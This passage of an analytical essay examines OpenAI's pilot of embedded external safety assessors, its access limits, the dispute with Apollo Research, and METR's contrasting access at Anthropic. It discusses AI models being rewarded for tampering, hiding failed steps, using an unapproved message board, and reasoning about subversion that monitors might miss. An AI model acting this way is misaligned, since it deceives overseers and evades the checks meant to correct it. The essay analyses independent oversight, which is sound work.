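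The letter's condition on redactions is stricter than it seems. The signatories would let a company redact information only to protect its intellectual property, security, public safety, personal privacy or customers' sensitive information. If Transluce found that OpenAI's staff knew for a month that an evaluation was broken and kept citing its results, OpenAI could ask Transluce to redact that fact because it is non-public. But OpenAI would have no ground for removing it under the letter's conditions, because it isn't a trade secret, it wouldn't help an attacker, and Transluce could report it without naming anyone.

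Three of Transluce's leaders, including its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Eight weeks later, Transluce agreed to a pilot that doesn't meet the letter's conditions. It called the pilot a first step and wrote that embedding would give it information outside evaluators had generally lacked, but acknowledged that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

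Apollo Research was in a similar position. In September, it argued that meaningful external testing required "employee-equivalent access". By November, it had accepted "scoped rules of access" and called the result a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations, which suggests it didn't consider the pilot a full embedded evaluation. EconoTimes reports that Apollo had said before the December dispute that the terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

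There is still a decent case for accepting imperfect terms. An assessor that accepts may find a serious fault in a model and will know better what to ask for next time, and it would learn nothing by refusing. But OpenAI gets to put the assessor's name on its announcement, and many people will notice the name without reading the terms. Transluce limited this problem by stating the shortfall in its own announcement.

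OpenAI's main defense on this point is that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. This is partly right, since the letter's signatories wrote that such conditions need to be standardized, codified and enforced, and that far more work is necessary. But they also said AEF-1 already had early adopters, including METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, the four-company exercise that OpenAI had joined in February. So OpenAI had some experience with a relevant standard, even if nobody had fully adapted it to embedded work.

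The lack of an industry standard doesn't excuse OpenAI from meeting the one its chief executive set. If "employee-like access" proved impractical, OpenAI could have explained which parts it couldn't provide and why.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the best available evidence of what broader access can produce. Anthropic says it has started giving a METR team employee-like access, and on 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on the company's internal data.

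METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report. According to NPR, the findings raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more powerful AI on its own.

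METR couldn't do the same study under the terms OpenAI has described. Measuring a rate of progress requires data on a series of models built at different times, and METR's main assignment at OpenAI is limited to one RL run. Even if METR found many kinds of misbehavior in that run, it still wouldn't know whether OpenAI's models are improving faster than they were last year.

The Anthropic report also shows that access guarantees little about publication. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That concern is serious, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would be useful to anyone trying to do the same, but it is also convenient for a company that doesn't want to help its competitors. With that evidence redacted, a reader who suspects that the true figure is 1.5, or 3, can't do much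 to check.

So METR saw the evidence behind the judgment it gave readers, but much of that evidence stayed private. Apollo's or Transluce's reports may be better documented, since OpenAI has not yet shown how much it will ask them to remove. But an assessor can report only on what it has seen, and METR seems to have seen much more at Anthropic.

In its principles for embedded evaluations, Apollo Research said such evaluations could also fail if they have too few resources or if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. It is unclear how much weight METR's findings carried at Anthropic. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones,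 so the filing doesn't establish that METR's report influenced the decision.

No known term of OpenAI's four agreements ties an assessor's findings to a decision about training or release. OpenAI could add one fairly easily, because it has already said that developers should need structured safety documentation to continue a frontier RL run. If that documentation had to include the assessor's conclusions and a written answer to each unfavorable one, OpenAI's managers would have to address those findings before the run continued.

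OpenAI has one advantage in this comparison because it brought in four organizations at once. Four teams with different methods should notice more than one team would, if each has enough access to use its method.

### Outside criticism and OpenAI's replies

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale complained to NPR about the limits on Slack and on conversations with staff, and said the assessors' scopes were very narrow. Von Arx asked people to imagine an actual employee who had no Slack account and could discuss the company's business only with approved colleagues.

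The comparison is a little unfair because employees need Slack to do any work, while assessors mostly need it to find things out. But finding things out is an assessor's whole job, and Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots."

Replying to critics on X, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". She added that these mattered most for assessing key safety claims.

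Ahmad and Von Arx can both be right, because one is talking about the depth of access and the other about its breadth. An assessor who can read an unreleased model's raw chains of thought has deep access, which outside testers have rarely had, but still might not know that a different model caused problems last month.

Depth is enough when OpenAI already knows which claims matter and where the relevant evidence is. If the question is whether a certain RL run rewarded tampering, a few people with the data and checkpoints from that run can make a lot of progress. Breadth matters for problems nobody has listed. Before July 2026, "Are agents using an unapproved message board?" would have been a strange question to include in an assessor's scope, and an assessor would have been far more likely to learn about the board through casual conversation with staff.

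Tomek Korbak, METR's former contact at OpenAI, wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that he thought OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly. Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, which fired him, but he also knows better than most people what outside investigators needed from the company.

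His contrast between access and a specific job goes slightly too far. Apollo chose to organize its work around specific claims because an assessor who looks at everything may end up with nothing definite to report. An accountant auditing a company also has a specific job, judging whether the accounts are accurate. The audit is useful because the accountant can ask for any invoice that bears on that question, including ones from a department the managers would rather not discuss. An assessor with a narrow question can likewise have broad access, and the trouble starts when a company uses the narrow question as a reason to limit that access.

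In OpenAI's other reply, spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that the company expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time and to share what it learned, to help establish good practice for the industry. Starting small is reasonable because four outside teams will be working with some of the company's most valuable secrets, and a mistake in the first month could end the program. Transluce's plans also support Raila's account, since OpenAI has agreed that both sides intend a broader follow-up in early 2027.

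OpenAI intends to deepen access, but it has not publicly committed to employee-like access by a certain date. If it had described the pilot in November as a step toward what Altman promised, critics could have measured its progress. Because the company didn't mention the pledge, it is unclear whether employee-like access is still the goal.

Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad the pilot is happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but should also be clear that it breaks Altman's commitment. This seems right. The announced terms are a large improvement on what outsiders could see at OpenAI a year earlier.

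### The dispute with Apollo

The argument moved from Altman's promise to the announcement in early December, when Meinke complained that OpenAI had reduced Apollo's assessment to "one part of one model's training". Faisal reports that Chen disputed that description of the initial access and said the company was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making while discussions are still on-going".

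According to Chen's complaint, the two sides were still discussing Apollo's access nearly three weeks after OpenAI had announced a signed agreement, and OpenAI had not yet decided. Either the agreement left the scope vague, or one side wanted to change it. OpenAI's published list for Apollo did not indicate that so much was unsettled.

Chen has a point that publishing complaints partway through makes negotiation harder, and OpenAI's managers may become more guarded with Apollo as a result. But Apollo had few other ways to press its case. If it had waited until its final report, readers would have learned about the narrow scope only after the pilot ended, when OpenAI could no longer fix it.

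OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "leaned into safety and walked the walk on it". Her statement did not address Meinke's complaint about which models and records Apollo could examine. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing a list of those models and records.

Nightingale sided with Apollo. In a memo that Faisal quotes, it said that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced, and had announced less than Altman had promised. It concluded that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Nightingale isn't one of the assessors, so its conclusion depends on how accurate its information about the terms is, and its founder had criticized the pilot from the start. But readers can check the conclusion by considering what Apollo would need to assess each of the four claims.

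The outcome also matters for regulation. Faisal reports that OpenAI has opposed government-led oversight on the grounds that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. OpenAI wants companies to host outside organizations such as Apollo instead. But expertise doesn't help an assessor who can't see the evidence, and lawmakers could at least give a government agency the legal power to demand it. If OpenAI won't show a chosen assessor enough to answer an agreed question, lawmakers have a good reason to doubt its proposal.

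As of 5 December, neither side had announced a settlement.

### What could Apollo still test?

Meinke didn't say which part of which model's training OpenAI had in mind. Suppose it is the reinforcement learning on programming tasks for one unreleased model, and that Apollo gets the data, rollouts and checkpoints from that part but nothing else.

Apollo could then examine part of the claim that training did not incentivize subversion. It could look for programming tasks that rewarded tampering, and one clear case would be enough to contradict the claim for that model. A clean result would be worth much less. Imagine that the full run contains 20 groups of tasks and that two of them reward subversion. If Apollo sees one group, chosen at random, it has a 10% chance of seeing a faulty one. With five groups, the chance is

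1 − (18 × 17 × 16 × 15 × 14) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 45%.

OpenAI wouldn't choose at random. If it picked the group its researchers understood best, they would probably have fixed the obvious faults already, and Apollo's chance of finding one would be below 10%.

Apollo could also misread what it found. A model rewarded for hiding failed steps in web-browsing tasks might start hiding them in programming tasks too. Apollo would see the habit in the programming rollouts but find nothing in the programming rewards to explain it. Apollo could test a checkpoint from before the programming stage to see whether the model already had the habit, but it would need the browsing data to find the cause.

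The claim about evaluations and red teaming would be affected least. To test it, Apollo mainly needs a model it can run, and the assumed access includes checkpoints. Apollo has done this sort of work from outside for years, most recently on GPT-5.6 Sol. But its results would apply to one model partway through training, and later training could make that model better or worse. Apollo could not run any other unreleased model that OpenAI's staff were using. It hardly needs to be embedded at OpenAI to test released models.

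Apollo could not assess the claim about internal use because the evidence is in records of models doing real work for OpenAI, which a training run doesn't contain. Training rollouts are a poor substitute because they show a model working on scored tasks, whereas a model used inside the company may be maintaining a monitor or preparing data for its successor, where it has something worth subverting.

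Apollo could test the remaining claim, that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, by planting sabotage in the programming tasks. It would also need access to the monitor that watches the run to learn whether anything would be flagged. The result would apply only to that stage of training. Apollo couldn't test how well OpenAI monitors agents working inside the company, where an undetected plan could do more damage.

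Nightingale's conclusion therefore holds under this reading. Apollo could test parts of three claims and no part of the fourth, and couldn't establish any of them for OpenAI's models in general. It might still find something alarming, which would be valuable despite the narrow scope. Its planned report on training incentives could go ahead with a more modest title. Its other report, which was supposed to cover evaluations, internal deployment and detectability, would have to leave out internal deployment.

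If Chen is right that the narrow access was only a beginning, most of this could be fixed. Training is a sensible place to start, because Apollo Research put it first among its own claims and OpenAI had always planned two stages. But the pilot lasts only four months. If it began on the day of the announcement, about a sixth of that time had passed by 5 December. If OpenAI opened its records of internal use in the middle of February, Apollo would have about 20 working days left. To read a random sample of 3,000 transcripts in that time, each of its six people would have to read 25 a day and do nothing else.
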